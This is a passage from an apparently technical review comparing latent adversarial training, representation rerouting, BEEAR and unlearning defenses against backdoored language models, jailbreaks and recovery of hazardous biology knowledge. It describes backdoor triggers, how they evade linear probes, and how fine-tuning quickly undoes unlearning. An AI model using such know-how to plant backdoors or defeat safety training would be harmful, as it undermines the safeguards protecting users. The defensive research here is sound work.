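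The approximate triggers raised the DPO-LAT rewards by another 0.5 to 1.1 points. With plain DPO, they helped considerably on the symbol string, somewhat on SpyL4bb, and hardly at all elsewhere. They may have helped so little on GlobalWarmingIsReal! because Cod's entry barely worked, as the model's average reward with it was still 0.30. But Cod's entry for CalatheaOrnata did work, lowering the reward to −6.09, yet DPO training with the approximate trigger left the real one as effective as before. As in *Sleeper Agents*, training on something close to the trigger did not remove the backdoor.

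DPO-LAT lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, only slightly. The original models scored 46.4%, the DPO models 46.4% to 46.6%, and nine of the ten DPO-LAT models 45.6% to 46.0%. The tenth, the GlobalWarmingIsReal! model trained with an approximate trigger, scored 44.1%, 2.3 points below its DPO counterpart. Sheshadri and colleagues summarize the drop as less than one percentage point, which overlooks this model. They tested only one model for each setting, so the larger drop could be due to chance in one training run.

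A more important limitation is that the backdoors, the defense and the reward model all use the same Anthropic preference data. The harmful answers used to train the defense therefore resemble the answers the backdoors were built to produce, and a real defender's examples would usually match less closely. The team also did not train the repaired models further to see whether the backdoors returned.

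Sheshadri and colleagues' results support the conclusion that LAT weakens backdoors made by poisoning human feedback when the defender has text close to the harmful output. They don't support the paper's broader suggestion that LAT is a solution to the sleeper agent problem. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested targeted LAT on sleeper agents, including the Llama models that resisted ordinary fine-tuning in the replication.

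### When a perturbation can replace the trigger

A trigger affects a model's output only through the activations it produces. If training makes the model behave well under every activation perturbation that could produce the same effect, the defender does not need to find the trigger.

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, plotted activations at layer 9 of six backdoored models, with and without the triggers. In the plots, each trigger moved the activations for different prompts in roughly the same direction. For example, if two prompts have activations (1, 2) and (5, 0) and the trigger moves them to (4, 2) and (8, 0), the shift is (3, 0) in both cases. If the shift were the same for every prompt, a perturbation of (3, 0) would reproduce the backdoor on any of them. The plots show only the directions in which activations vary most, so they could hide differences between prompts.

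The bound ε must be large enough to allow such a shift, but if it is too large, the search can reach states that no input produces. Casper and colleagues note that the bound is difficult to choose in a principled way.

Even with a suitable bound, the search may find a route to the same output that doesn't use the backdoor. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer if the first number in its activation exceeds 2 or the second exceeds 3, and the trigger works by raising the second. Starting from (0, 0), a search for the easiest route could keep finding perturbations such as (2.1, 0). Training would block that route but leave the backdoor intact. A later search may then raise the second number instead, but only if the gradient points in that direction. If the backdoor responds only to a very specific pattern, the gradient may not point toward it.

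A real backdoor can have this kind of separate route. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces how a trigger makes a model switch from English to French. Attention heads in the early layers combine the trigger's tokens into a signal at the last position of the prompt. In the middle layers, this signal is at right angles to the direction that normally distinguishes the two languages, so linear probes still classify the text as English. The last layer's feed-forward network then turns the signal into French.

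LAT can reach the trigger's signal even though it is at right angles to the usual language direction, because an L2 bound allows perturbations in every direction. But a search for perturbations that produce French could succeed with the usual direction and never use the trigger's. Perturbing several layers may help, because the two signals converge before the final layer produces its output. Training the later layers to resist the usual direction might then also protect against the trigger, but no one has tested LAT on this backdoor.

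The response a backdoor produces matters as much as how the model arrives at it. General harmful text would be a poor guide to a backdoor that inserts subtle flaws into working code, because the backdoored answer may look almost the same as a good one.

### One perturbation for every prompt

Zeng and colleagues turned their observation into a defense that they designed specifically for backdoors. Targeted LAT searches for a new perturbation for every prompt, whereas BEEAR searches for a single perturbation δ that works on all of them:

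$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(F(x_i,\delta),\,y_h^i\big) - L\big(F(x_i,\delta),\,y_s^i\big)\Big]$$

Targeted latent adversarial training adds a perturbation to the activations of the last few prompt tokens at one layer, chosen to make an unwanted answer likely and a safe one unlikely. The unwanted answer can be as short as the word "Sure", so the defender needs no samples of the backdoor's actual output. The model is then trained to give the safe answer despite the perturbation, and to keep answering ordinary requests well.

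A perturbation shared across prompts cannot rely on the details of any one prompt, which should make it more like a trigger that works everywhere. However, it could miss a backdoor whose effect varies between prompts. The formula does not limit the perturbation's length. Its second term can also keep falling as the safe answer becomes less likely, even if the unwanted answer does not become more likely. Targeted LAT's loss against jailbreaks avoids this because neither of its terms can fall below zero.

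The team tested BEEAR on eight backdoored models, including five versions of Llama-2-7B-chat that they had fine-tuned with different triggers and the contest's CalatheaOrnata and GlobalWarmingIsReal! models. BEEAR lowered the ASR from over 95% to under 1% on the backdoors planted through human feedback. Both contest models are among the four on which DPO-LAT also worked well, so the results do not show whether BEEAR would do better on ILoveAppleJuice.

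The eighth model was a version of Mistral-7B trained on the code data from *Sleeper Agents*. BEEAR reduced its rate of inserting vulnerabilities from 47% to 0%. This is the closest existing test of latent training on a sleeper agent, but the backdoor was unreliable to begin with, and the defense used more closely matched data than someone who had only downloaded the model would have. The team set aside 5% of the 210,494 examples in the backdoor's training collection for the defense and used the rest to plant the backdoor.

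### Untargeted LAT on planted backdoors

Without a target, LAT gives much less consistent results. Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in each of several models, then tested how well fine-tuning on clean data removed them when combined with LAT, with adversarial training on the inputs or their embeddings, or with random perturbations of the activations. On an image classifier whose triggers were small patches, LAT improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and backdoor removal 68% more than input-level adversarial training did. The advantage was 1.5% when the triggers were natural features of the images, and 1.0% on a text classifier.

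The text-generation experiments used Llama-2-7B-chat and triggers that made it output strings of nonsense. Each backdoor came from 25 poisoned examples among 20,000. Two versions of the model had the same backdoors, one fine-tuned on Anthropic's preference data and the other on BeaverTails, a collection of answers labeled harmful or harmless. LAT at layer 4 removed the backdoors better than embedding-space training did in the first version, but worse in the second. In some runs, LAT, embedding-space training and random perturbations strengthened the backdoors.

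Nothing steers an untargeted search toward those particular nonsense strings, since almost any other wrong output also raises the loss. A classifier has far fewer possible outputs, so the search is more likely to find the backdoor's response. Targeted LAT narrows the search, but to use it here the defender would have needed some idea of what the strings looked like. It did better on the contest models partly because the defender already knew that the output to prevent was harmful text, which made the problem easier.

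### What rerouting should do

There appears to be no published test of RR for removing backdoors. RR needs examples of the harmful output, but not the trigger, the request or a search for perturbations. For the five contest models, a defender could reroute activations on the harmful answers in the Anthropic data and use ordinary conversations as the retain set.

A trigger that unlocks harmful answers works much like a jailbreak suffix, and RR greatly reduced the success rate of jailbreak suffixes. RR also acts as the model writes its answer. Even if the trigger itself didn't cause rerouting in the middle layers, the first harmful words would become part of the model's input, and their activations could cause it.

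This protection is less certain when the trigger changes the activations on the answer itself. In the RR model that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied, gradual conversations made the activations on harmful answers resemble those on harmless ones. The password-lock experiment by Le and colleagues points to a similar risk, since RR training on inputs without the password left the model's behavior with the password almost unchanged.

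RR would also struggle with a backdoor whose output the defender had not anticipated. If the model inserts vulnerabilities into code, examples of violent or fraudulent text would probably not cover that behavior, and a retain set containing ordinary code could preserve the activations that RR needs to change. Targeted LAT also needs relevant examples, but RR must in addition separate vulnerable code from ordinary code when their activations may be very similar.

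*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* defines a repaired model as one that responds to a triggered request as if the trigger were absent, which for a harmful request usually means refusing. Even successful rerouting would not meet this definition, because RR would often produce garbled text instead, and an attacker could still use the trigger to disrupt the model. The contest models and their reward model are public, so researchers could test RR on them, but they would need to measure coherence as well as reward.

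## Adding latent adversaries to a fixed-target loss in unlearning

The most direct tests of combining the two methods come from unlearning. Sheshadri and colleagues started with RMU, a loss that moves activations on unwanted text toward one random vector. They added a latent adversary, a search for the perturbation that best restores the unwanted text, and called the combination RMU-LAT. A year later, O'Brien and colleagues added latent adversaries to RR's cosine loss.

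### The task

Sheshadri and colleagues wanted to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B and keep everything else. The forget set was a collection of documents on both subjects that accompanies the WMDP benchmark, and the retain set was WikiText. They trained the model on documents but tested it with multiple-choice questions, so a low score can't come simply from training on the test format.

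Before unlearning, Zephyr answers 62.5% of the biology questions and 43.2% of the cyber questions correctly. Random guessing would get 25% right, so unlearning can lower accuracy to chance by removing about 37 points in biology but only 18 in cyber. The team measured general ability with MMLU and AGIEval, a set of questions from exams written for people.

### One step of RMU-LAT

Each step begins with a passage x_f from the text to forget. With the weights fixed, the search adds a perturbation δ to the activations just before the layer where RMU's loss acts. It adjusts δ to make each token t_j of the passage as probable as possible, given the tokens before it:

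$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon}\; -\sum_j \log P_\theta\big(t_j \mid t_{<j};\, \delta\big)$$

The perturbation then stays in place while the weights change. The model must send its activations to RMU's usual target in spite of it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\big\lVert h_{\text{new}}(t;\delta^*) - c\,\mathbf{u}\big\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

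𝓛_retain is RMU's usual retain loss, computed without any perturbation. The target c**u** has length c = 6.5, and α is 1,200, so a squared distance of 0.01 on retain text counts as much as one of 12 on forbidden text. (The formula in the paper adds δ directly to h_new, but the team describes placing it before the RMU layer, as here.)

Suppose the target is (10, 0), the residual stream before the RMU layer is (4, 1), and the layer has learned to add (6, −1). The stream reaches the target, so the loss is zero and provides no further gradient. Now suppose the search finds that adding (−2, 3) to the stream before the layer makes the model produce the forbidden text again. This perturbation changes the stream to (2, 4), and the layer then moves it to (8, 3). The loss is now 13, so training continues until the layer also cancels the perturbation.

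*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) offers a similar explanation for a different kind of adversary, one that changes the model's weights. Its hypothesis is that ordinary unlearning leaves harmful mechanisms dormant, and that training cannot remove them in that state because no gradient reaches them. An adversary reactivates the mechanisms so that training can remove them.

The attack and the defense in RMU-LAT optimize different objectives. The attack optimizes a perturbation to restore text, while the defense uses a loss that depends only on the activations. A perturbation that restores the text well may therefore barely affect RMU's loss, if it changes the activations only a little.

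### Scores before relearning

RMU-LAT lowered the cyber score from RMU's 28.4% to 24.4%, which is no better than guessing, and it also lowered the biology score more than RMU did. However, adding LAT also lowered the MMLU score by 1.2 points. RMU alone had reduced the AGIEval score from 39.5% to 35.8%, and adding LAT reduced it further to 33.7%.

These are averages over three training runs with different random seeds. The standard error is 0.8 points for each cyber score, so the difference of 4.0 points has a standard error of about 1.1. With three runs per method, a difference has to be about 2.8 times its standard error to meet the usual 95% criterion, and this one is 3.5 times. The drop on AGIEval is 3.3 times its standard error. So the evidence that LAT improved unlearning on cyber is about as strong as the evidence that it reduced general ability.

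### Relearning from two examples

The team then tried to bring the knowledge back. They picked two random examples from the relevant forget set, trained the model on only those two for 20 steps, and tested it after 5, 10 and 20 steps. They reported the highest of the three scores, since an attacker could stop at the best point.

This very small attack raised the biology and cyber scores by an average of 15.7 points. Two passages could hardly contain the answers to so many questions, so most of the recovered knowledge must still have been in the weights.

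The table gives scores in percent, with standard errors. It includes gradient ascent (GA), a second unlearning method tested with and without LAT.

| Method | Biology after relearning | Cyber after relearning | AGIEval before relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 63.0 ± 1.5 | 42.2 ± 0.9 | 30.2 |
| GA-LAT | 55.4 ± 3.8 | 40.0 ± 1.1 | 32.1 |
| RMU | 50.3 ± 5.8 | 35.0 ± 1.2 | 35.8 |
| RMU-LAT | 43.0 ± 7.4 | 31.0 ± 2.0 | 33.7 |

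After relearning, the RMU model had about two thirds of Zephyr's original biology knowledge and the RMU-LAT model had about half, measured as accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. But the difference of 7.3 points is smaller than its standard error of 9.4, so it could easily be chance. The 4.0-point difference on cyber is 1.7 times its standard error, which is also inconclusive. LAT did better in all four comparisons, which is more persuasive than any one of them but still not strong evidence with so few runs.

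Sheshadri and colleagues summarize the results as the share of the score lost in unlearning that relearning recovered. Averaged over both base methods and both subjects, relearning recovered 74.7% of the loss without LAT and 59.9% with it. For RMU on cyber, it raised the score from 28.4% to 35.0%, recovering 45% of the drop from the original 43.2%. For RMU-LAT, it raised the score from 24.4% to 31.0%, recovering 35% of the drop.

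Both cyber scores therefore rose by the same 6.6 points, so the RMU-LAT model didn't relearn more slowly by this measure. It recovered a smaller share of the gap because its gap was larger. The lower starting point is still useful because the model also ended lower, and an attacker cares mostly about the final score. But the percentages suggest more resistance to relearning than the cyber scores support. A later independent benchmark was also less favorable to RMU with LAT.

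Researchers have since tried to slow relearning without a latent adversary. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) traces the weakness to RMU's gradient. Much of it lies along the directions in which activations already vary most, and relearning easily reverses changes there. The paper's variant of RMU removes those directions from the activation before computing its distance from the random target. If activations vary mainly along the horizontal axis, for example, the loss treats (9, 2) as (0, 2), so the part of the gradient that depends on the input acts only vertically. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) instead adds another training stage after RMU. On Llama-3.2-3B, this stage reduced how much WMDP knowledge the model recovered under both harmful and harmless fine-tuning, and made it easier for the model to learn a new task.

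### The same adversary on other base methods

GA trains a model to make the forbidden text less probable and sets no target for its activations. If LAT helps GA as much as it helps RMU, then LAT's benefit doesn't depend on a fixed-target loss.

The team's version of gradient ascent (GA) applies the −log(1 − p) term from targeted LAT's jailbreak defense to each forbidden token, where p is the token's probability. Training therefore stops lowering that probability once the token is unlikely. GA-LAT keeps this loss and adds the same search for latent perturbations as RMU-LAT.

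Before relearning, LAT lowered GA's biology score from 37.4% to 26.9%. After relearning, GA scored 7.6 points lower on biology and 2.2 lower on cyber with LAT than without it, while RMU scored 7.3 and 4.0 points lower. These gains are too similar and too uncertain to suggest that LAT works especially well with a fixed-target loss. LAT also raised GA's AGIEval score but lowered RMU's.

The base method mattered at least as much as LAT. After relearning, RMU alone scored lower than GA-LAT on biology and cyber and higher on AGIEval. GA without LAT regained all of its biology knowledge.

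The team also tested LAT on unlearning the Harry Potter books. An existing method, Who's Harry Potter (WHP), rewrites the books with generic names and details and fine-tunes the model on the result. The team's contrastive version, WHP-C, also lowers the probability of the original text. The LAT adversary searched for perturbations that restored the original text. The table shows how familiar Llama-2-7B-chat remained with the books in four harder tests, where lower is better.

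| Test | Original | WHP | WHP-C | WHP-C with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in Spanish | 0.683 | 0.040 | 0.038 | 0.012 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 0.463 | 0.059 | 0.066 | 0.034 |
| Summary of the books in the prompt | 0.575 | 0.071 | 0.116 | 0.039 |
| Text from the books in the prompt | 0.705 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| MMLU (%) | 46.7 | 46.3 | 45.6 | 43.9 |

LAT clearly improved the first three results but lowered MMLU by another 1.7 points. WHP had already removed most of the measured familiarity, so LAT's further reduction was small compared with the original scores, though large compared with what remained.

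A second version of the experiment shows that this gain depends on the setup. An L2 bound treats every direction alike, although activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If the typical variation is 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a perturbation of length 5 is modest in the first and extreme in the second. The team rescaled the space to even out these differences, searched for perturbations there, and converted them back. They also trained a LoRA adapter. With these changes, LAT made little difference to familiarity under jailbreak prompts (0.052 without it and 0.050 with it) or with a summary (0.130 and 0.119), but it no longer lowered MMLU. Because the team introduced the rescaling and the adapter together, it's unclear which weakened the effect.

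### Latent adversaries with the cosine loss

The random target in RMU differs from RR's, so RMU-LAT does not show what latent adversaries would add to RR itself. *Training with Honeypots* writes the rerouting loss as a sum over layers ℓ. With a latent adversary, the joint loss in its simplest form would be

$$\min_{\theta}\; c_s\sum_{\ell}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\cos\big(h^{\ell}_{\text{frozen}}(x_s),\, h^{\ell}_{\text{new}}(x_s;\delta^*)\big)\Big) + c_r\,\mathcal{L}_r, \qquad \delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon} -\log P_\theta(x_s;\delta)$$

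where x_s is harmful text and 𝓛_r is RR's retain loss, computed without a perturbation.

In the earlier two-number example, the perturbation (1.2, 1.6) undid RR by moving the rerouted activation to (5.2, −1.4). Under the joint loss, training continues because that perturbed activation has a cosine of 0.37 with the original, (3, 4). Training can stop when the unperturbed activation reaches (2.8, −4.6), because the same perturbation then moves it only to (4, −3), which is at right angles to the original. Training against the adversary therefore adds a margin that RR's own loss does not provide. This works here because the direction that restores compliance is also the one RR's loss is based on, but the two could differ in a real model.

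O'Brien and colleagues combined RR with LAT to compare it with filtering pretraining data. They applied RR at layers 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, placed adversaries at the same layers, and ran each adversarial search for only four steps. RR performed comparably overall with and without LAT, although the combination tended to resist some prompt-based attacks better.

EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* page describes the released models and gives their exact scores. The team measured hazardous-biology knowledge in two formats. The first has 868 multiple-choice questions, chosen because other models could not guess the answers from the options alone. The second, called cloze, has 1,076 questions and scores each possible answer separately, so the model never compares the options. All scores in the table are percentages.

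| Pretraining data | Added defense | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, cloze | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 55.8 |
| Unfiltered | RR | 29.5 | 29.1 | 43.6 | 50.5 |
| Unfiltered | RR and LAT | 27.4 | 24.4 | 42.7 | 54.9 |
| Weaker filter | None | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 55.8 |
| Weaker filter | RR | 25.5 | 26.8 | 41.5 | 54.4 |
| Weaker filter | RR and LAT | 30.0 | 23.9 | 43.5 | 55.8 |
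| Stronger filter | None | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.9 |
| Stronger filter | RR | 25.0 | 26.1 | 39.5 | 48.0 |
| Stronger filter | RR and LAT | 27.8 | 24.0 | 42.1 | 56.2 |

On the unfiltered model, adding LAT to RR lowered both biology scores and restored most of the accuracy lost with RR alone on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. On the filtered models, RR alone reduced multiple-choice accuracy to about chance, while the versions with LAT scored 3 to 4 points higher and kept more general ability. Perhaps the combined training changed these models less. Each row describes a single model, and the limited number of questions gives each biology score a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

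The adversaries changed activations during training, whereas fine-tuning changes weights, which may be why harmless fine-tuning undid RR even with LAT added.

### A moving target with latent adversaries

A related test concerns jailbreaks. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, extended RR with a triplet loss, which compares two distances. For each harmful activation h in the trained model, it is

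$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(d(h, p) - d(h, h_{\text{frozen}}) + m\big)$$

Here p is the average harmful activation in the current batch, d is a distance and m is a margin. With a margin of 5, an activation 2 away from the average and 10 away from its original position has zero loss. If it were only 4 away from its original position, the loss would be 3. The average moves during training, so the target isn't fixed, unlike in RMU. A second triplet loss keeps harmless activations near their original positions and away from the harmful average.

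The adversary is a small linear module at a random layer, trained to make harmful answers likely. It replaces searching for a separate perturbation for each request. During training, 30% of the harmful activations come from the model with this module in place.

On Llama-3-8B, the results depend on the attack and the grader. Simko and colleagues ran six versions of an attack on the input embeddings against 41 harmful requests and kept the most harmful answer to each. Adding the adversary reduced successes from five to two according to a StrongREJECT classifier, but increased them from 27 to 31 according to HarmBench's grader. The researchers prefer StrongREJECT because HarmBench's grader often classifies an answer as harmful based on its opening words, even if the rest is incoherent. Under a strengthened version of GCG on 80 requests, successes rose from zero to two according to StrongREJECT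 and from zero to three according to HarmBench's grader. These counts show no consistent advantage from adding the adversary, although Simko and colleagues conclude that the version with it performs best.

Both versions were more robust than the published RR model, against which the embedding attack succeeded 12 times as judged by StrongREJECT and 37 times as judged by HarmBench. Most of the improvement therefore came from the new loss and training data rather than the adversary.

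### Moving activations after training

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) combine the two ideas in a different order in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*. Their method, LATPC, trains a model to refuse under perturbations, then shifts its activations during inference. The shift is meant to reduce over-refusal, a common side effect of adversarial training.

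LATPC's training stage is a variant of refusal-feature adversarial training, so it needs no gradient search. At each step, LATPC takes 128 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and computes the average difference in activations between the two requests in a pair. It then uses only the entries of that difference that vary least across pairs as the perturbation.

For the second stage, a linear classifier at each layer learns to separate ordinary harmless requests from harmless ones that look suspicious. If it gives a request more than a small probability P₀ of being suspicious, the method moves the activation just far enough to bring the probability down to P₀. With classifier weights w and bias b, the new activation is

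$$\tilde{h} = h + \frac{\sigma^{-1}(P_0) - w\cdot h - b}{\lVert w\rVert}\,\cdot\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

where σ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding classifier score. Suppose w is (3, 4), b is zero and P₀ is 0.7%, which corresponds to a score of −5. An activation of (2, 1) has a score of 10. The formula moves it by 3 in the direction opposite to w, to (0.2, −1.4), which has a score of −5.

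Yi and colleagues tested this stage on three models with an adaptive attack that searches for effective prompt templates. They measured over-refusal on 130 harmless but suspicious-looking requests from OR-Bench. The table gives percentages.

| Model | ASR without shift | ASR with shift | Over-refusal without shift | Over-refusal with shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 67.9 | 13.8 | 52.3 | 36.2 |
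| Mistral-7B | 10.7 | 26.4 | 83.1 | 45.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.5 | 33.1 |

The shift reduced over-refusal in all three models. The size of the reduction on Llama-3 is uncertain, because the paper's main comparison gives 26.2% for the full method, not 36.2%. Both figures are below the 44.6% the team measured for targeted LAT, but targeted LAT resisted PAIR better, with an attack success rate of 11.3% compared with 17.0%.

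The effect on attacks is harder to explain. The classifier learns only from harmless requests, some ordinary and some suspicious-looking, so nothing prevents it from also shifting the activations on truly harmful ones. That should make the model more likely to comply, as happened with Mistral, but on Llama-3 the attack success rate fell by 54 points. The low rate also depends on the requests, since the same attack succeeded against the full LATPC model 63% of the time on AdvBench.

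## An independent benchmark of both methods on Llama-3-8B

Zou and colleagues tested RR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted LAT on the same model. The two papers report different attack success rates (ASR, in percent) for the undefended model, so it would be a mistake to rank the methods by comparing results across the papers.

| Attack on the undefended model | RR paper, HarmBench grader | LAT paper, HarmBench grader | LAT paper, StrongREJECT |
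|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | 12.4 | 10.4 | 8.6 |
| PAIR | 18.7 | 54.0 | 8.9 |
| GCG | 44.5 | 59.6 | 19.7 |
| Prefilling | 84.9 | 72.9 | 48.8 |

The two papers' HarmBench figures are nearly equal without an attack. The LAT paper's figure is almost three times the RR paper's under PAIR, but lower under prefilling.

Grading probably accounts for much of the gap. In the LAT paper alone, switching from StrongREJECT to HarmBench's grader raises PAIR's ASR sixfold. Zou and colleagues also used HarmBench's grader, but they checked its results by hand, which should have removed many false successes. PAIR may be especially prone to these because it rewords the request, and a grader can misclassify the answer to a milder question as harmful. Attack settings also matter. PAIR and GCG are searches, so a longer search or a stronger attacking model succeeds more often, and the strength of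 prefilling depends on the opening the attacker writes. The teams may also have given the model different requests.

These differences can easily produce a false ranking. Under PAIR, RR and LAT training each prevented about 60% of the successful attacks on Llama-3. RR reduced compliance from 18.7% to 7.5% of requests in one paper, and LAT reduced it from 8.9% to 3.3% in the other. Comparing only the final rates would make LAT look better. Even the percentages prevented are only roughly comparable, because grading errors may not shrink in proportion to real successes.

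The undefended model's general-ability scores also differ between the two papers. It scores 65.6% on MMLU in the RR paper and 63.8% in the LAT paper. On MT-Bench it scores 8.05 and 8.39 respectively, and the difference may be because Sheshadri and colleagues used a single-turn version. Neither team tested the other's model, and Sheshadri and colleagues left a comparison with RR to future work.

### One set of tests for eight methods

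A fair comparison needs one team to run the same tests on both methods. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this for unlearning and, on a smaller scale, for jailbreaks. The work is independent of the RR team, but Casper, Aidan Ewart and Dylan Hadfield-Menell also co-wrote the paper that introduced targeted LAT. Two other members of the benchmark team had developed competing methods. Any bias from these ties should have favored LAT, which makes its weak results more credible.

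For the unlearning tests, the team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to lose the hazardous biology knowledge that WMDP measures. Each method used 1,600 passages of hazardous text and up to 1,600 passages of WikiText as the retain set. The team saved eight evenly spaced checkpoints from each training run, so the eight methods produced 64 models. A public model from the developers of one method brought the total to 65.

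RR, RMU and RMU with LAT were three of the methods. The other five were:

- Gradient difference, which raises the training loss on hazardous text while keeping it low on the retain set.
- RepNoise, which makes activations on hazardous text resemble random noise.
- ELM, which trains the model to write as if it had never learned the subject.
- PB&J, which applies projections to the activations, chosen to do the most damage on hazardous text and the least elsewhere.
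- TAR (tamper attack resistance), which trains the model against a simulated attacker who fine-tunes its weights.

RR with LAT was not among them, so the benchmark tests the combination only with RMU's fixed random target.

Of the eleven attacks, five change only the input text. The other six are model-tampering attacks: two perturb the model's input embeddings or hidden activations, one deletes some of its weights, and three fine-tune it. The team designed every attack to work on any question, so a large rise in the score means the model had kept the knowledge. Small rises are less informative, because the best text attack also raised the original model's score, from 0.70 to 0.75.

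### Calculating the unlearning score

Good unlearning lowers the WMDP score without lowering anything else. Che and colleagues combine the two aims in one number:

$$S = \frac{(W_0 - W) - (U_0 - U)}{W_0 - 0.25}, \qquad U = \tfrac{1}{4}\,\text{MMLU} + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\text{AGIEval} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{MT-Bench}$$

W is the model's score on the WMDP biology questions, and U is its general usefulness. W₀ and U₀ are the original model's values, and 0.25 is the WMDP score expected from guessing. All scores run from 0 to 1, with MT-Bench divided by ten. MT-Bench gets half the weight because it is the only one of the three tests that measures whether the model can write fluently. A model scores 1 if its WMDP score falls to 0.25 and its general usefulness doesn't drop, and the original model scores 0.

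For each method, the table shows results for the checkpoint with the highest unlearning score. The two attack columns give the WMDP score under the most effective attack of each kind.

| Method | Unlearning score | MMLU | AGIEval | MT-Bench | WMDP before attack | WMDP, best text attack | WMDP, best tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
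| RR | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| ELM | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| RMU | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| RMU with LAT | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
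| TAR | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

The original model's usefulness is 0.16 + 0.1025 + 0.39 = 0.6525. The same sum gives 0.6425 for RR, 0.5925 for RMU and 0.6025 for RMU with LAT. Their unlearning scores follow directly:

| Method | Knowledge removed (W₀ − W) | Usefulness lost (U₀ − U) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.43 / 0.45 = 0.96 |
| RMU | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.38 / 0.45 = 0.84 |
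| RMU with LAT | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.33 / 0.45 = 0.73 |

RR and RMU removed the same amount of knowledge, but RR did much less damage to the rest of the model. Adding LAT to RMU raised its score for preserving usefulness by 0.01 but lowered its score for removing knowledge by 0.06. The ranking would be the same if the three tests of usefulness were weighted equally, with RR scoring 0.96, RMU 0.87 and RMU with LAT 0.75.

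### Starting level and rise under attack

A model's WMDP score after an attack depends on how much knowledge it showed beforehand and how much the attack brought back. Adding LAT to RMU mainly affected the starting score, which was 6 percentage points higher with LAT. The best text attack raised the score by 8 points for RMU and 7 for RMU with LAT, while the best tampering attack raised it by 31 and 32 points, respectively. The model with LAT therefore ended with a higher score in both cases.

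On Zephyr-7B, Sheshadri and colleagues had found the reverse for cyber knowledge, where the LAT version started 4 points lower and relearning raised both versions' scores equally. LAT shifted the starting score in opposite directions in the two experiments, but the rise stayed almost the same with or without it. The result also reverses on the measure Sheshadri and colleagues preferred, the share of the lost score that an attack recovers. On Llama-3, the best tampering attack recovered 70% of what RMU had removed and 84% of what RMU with LAT had removed.

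Tuning may explain part of the disagreement, since LAT is sensitive to its settings. Che and colleagues list the same training settings for RMU with and without LAT, including the layers, learning rate, target vector length and retain loss weight. The adversary makes RMU's target harder to reach, so a setting that suits RMU alone may be too weak once LAT is added. The training objective also has a gap, because on hazardous text RMU-LAT computes its loss only while the perturbation is present. Nothing directly trains the unperturbed activations, which produce the score before an attack.

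The team picked each saved copy by its unlearning score, which does not account for attacks. Another copy from the same run might have withstood attacks better but been less useful. The team also tuned every method to progress gradually over the eight copies, which suits a study of how robustness develops but may not give the best final model.

WMDP has more than a thousand biology questions, so the choice of questions adds an error of only about 1.4 points to each score. Variation between training runs is harder to judge because the benchmark has one run per method. When Sheshadri and colleagues ran RMU and RMU-LAT three times each, the biology scores after relearning had standard errors of 6 to 7 points. A 6-point difference between two single runs is therefore weak evidence that LAT makes RMU worse, though it counts against the claim that LAT reliably improves it.

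RR resisted text attacks much better than tampering. Its score rose by only 2 points under the best text attack, less than the original model's did, but by 40 points under the best tampering attack, which recovered 91% of the knowledge RR had appeared to remove. Five of the other seven methods ended with less hazardous knowledge than RR after tampering. RR did have the highest unlearning score, but the team calculated that score before any attack. The results therefore do not support the claim by O'Brien and colleagues, who later chose RR as a baseline, that this benchmark showed RR to be the state of the art in resisting tampering.

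RR and RMU also differed in more than their loss. Che and colleagues followed the original papers in training RR through small LoRA adapters and RMU by adjusting the model's own weights, so the adapters may account for some of RR's advantage in usefulness. All of these results come from a single base model, and the team cautions that other models may behave differently.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning brought back more knowledge than any other kind of attack. Che and colleagues report that, for every method that had kept the model useful, it could raise the WMDP score by more than 30 points in 16 training steps or fewer. For six of the eight methods, a single step on biology text without the hazardous content raised the score by more than 25 points, so most of the missing knowledge must have survived in the weights.

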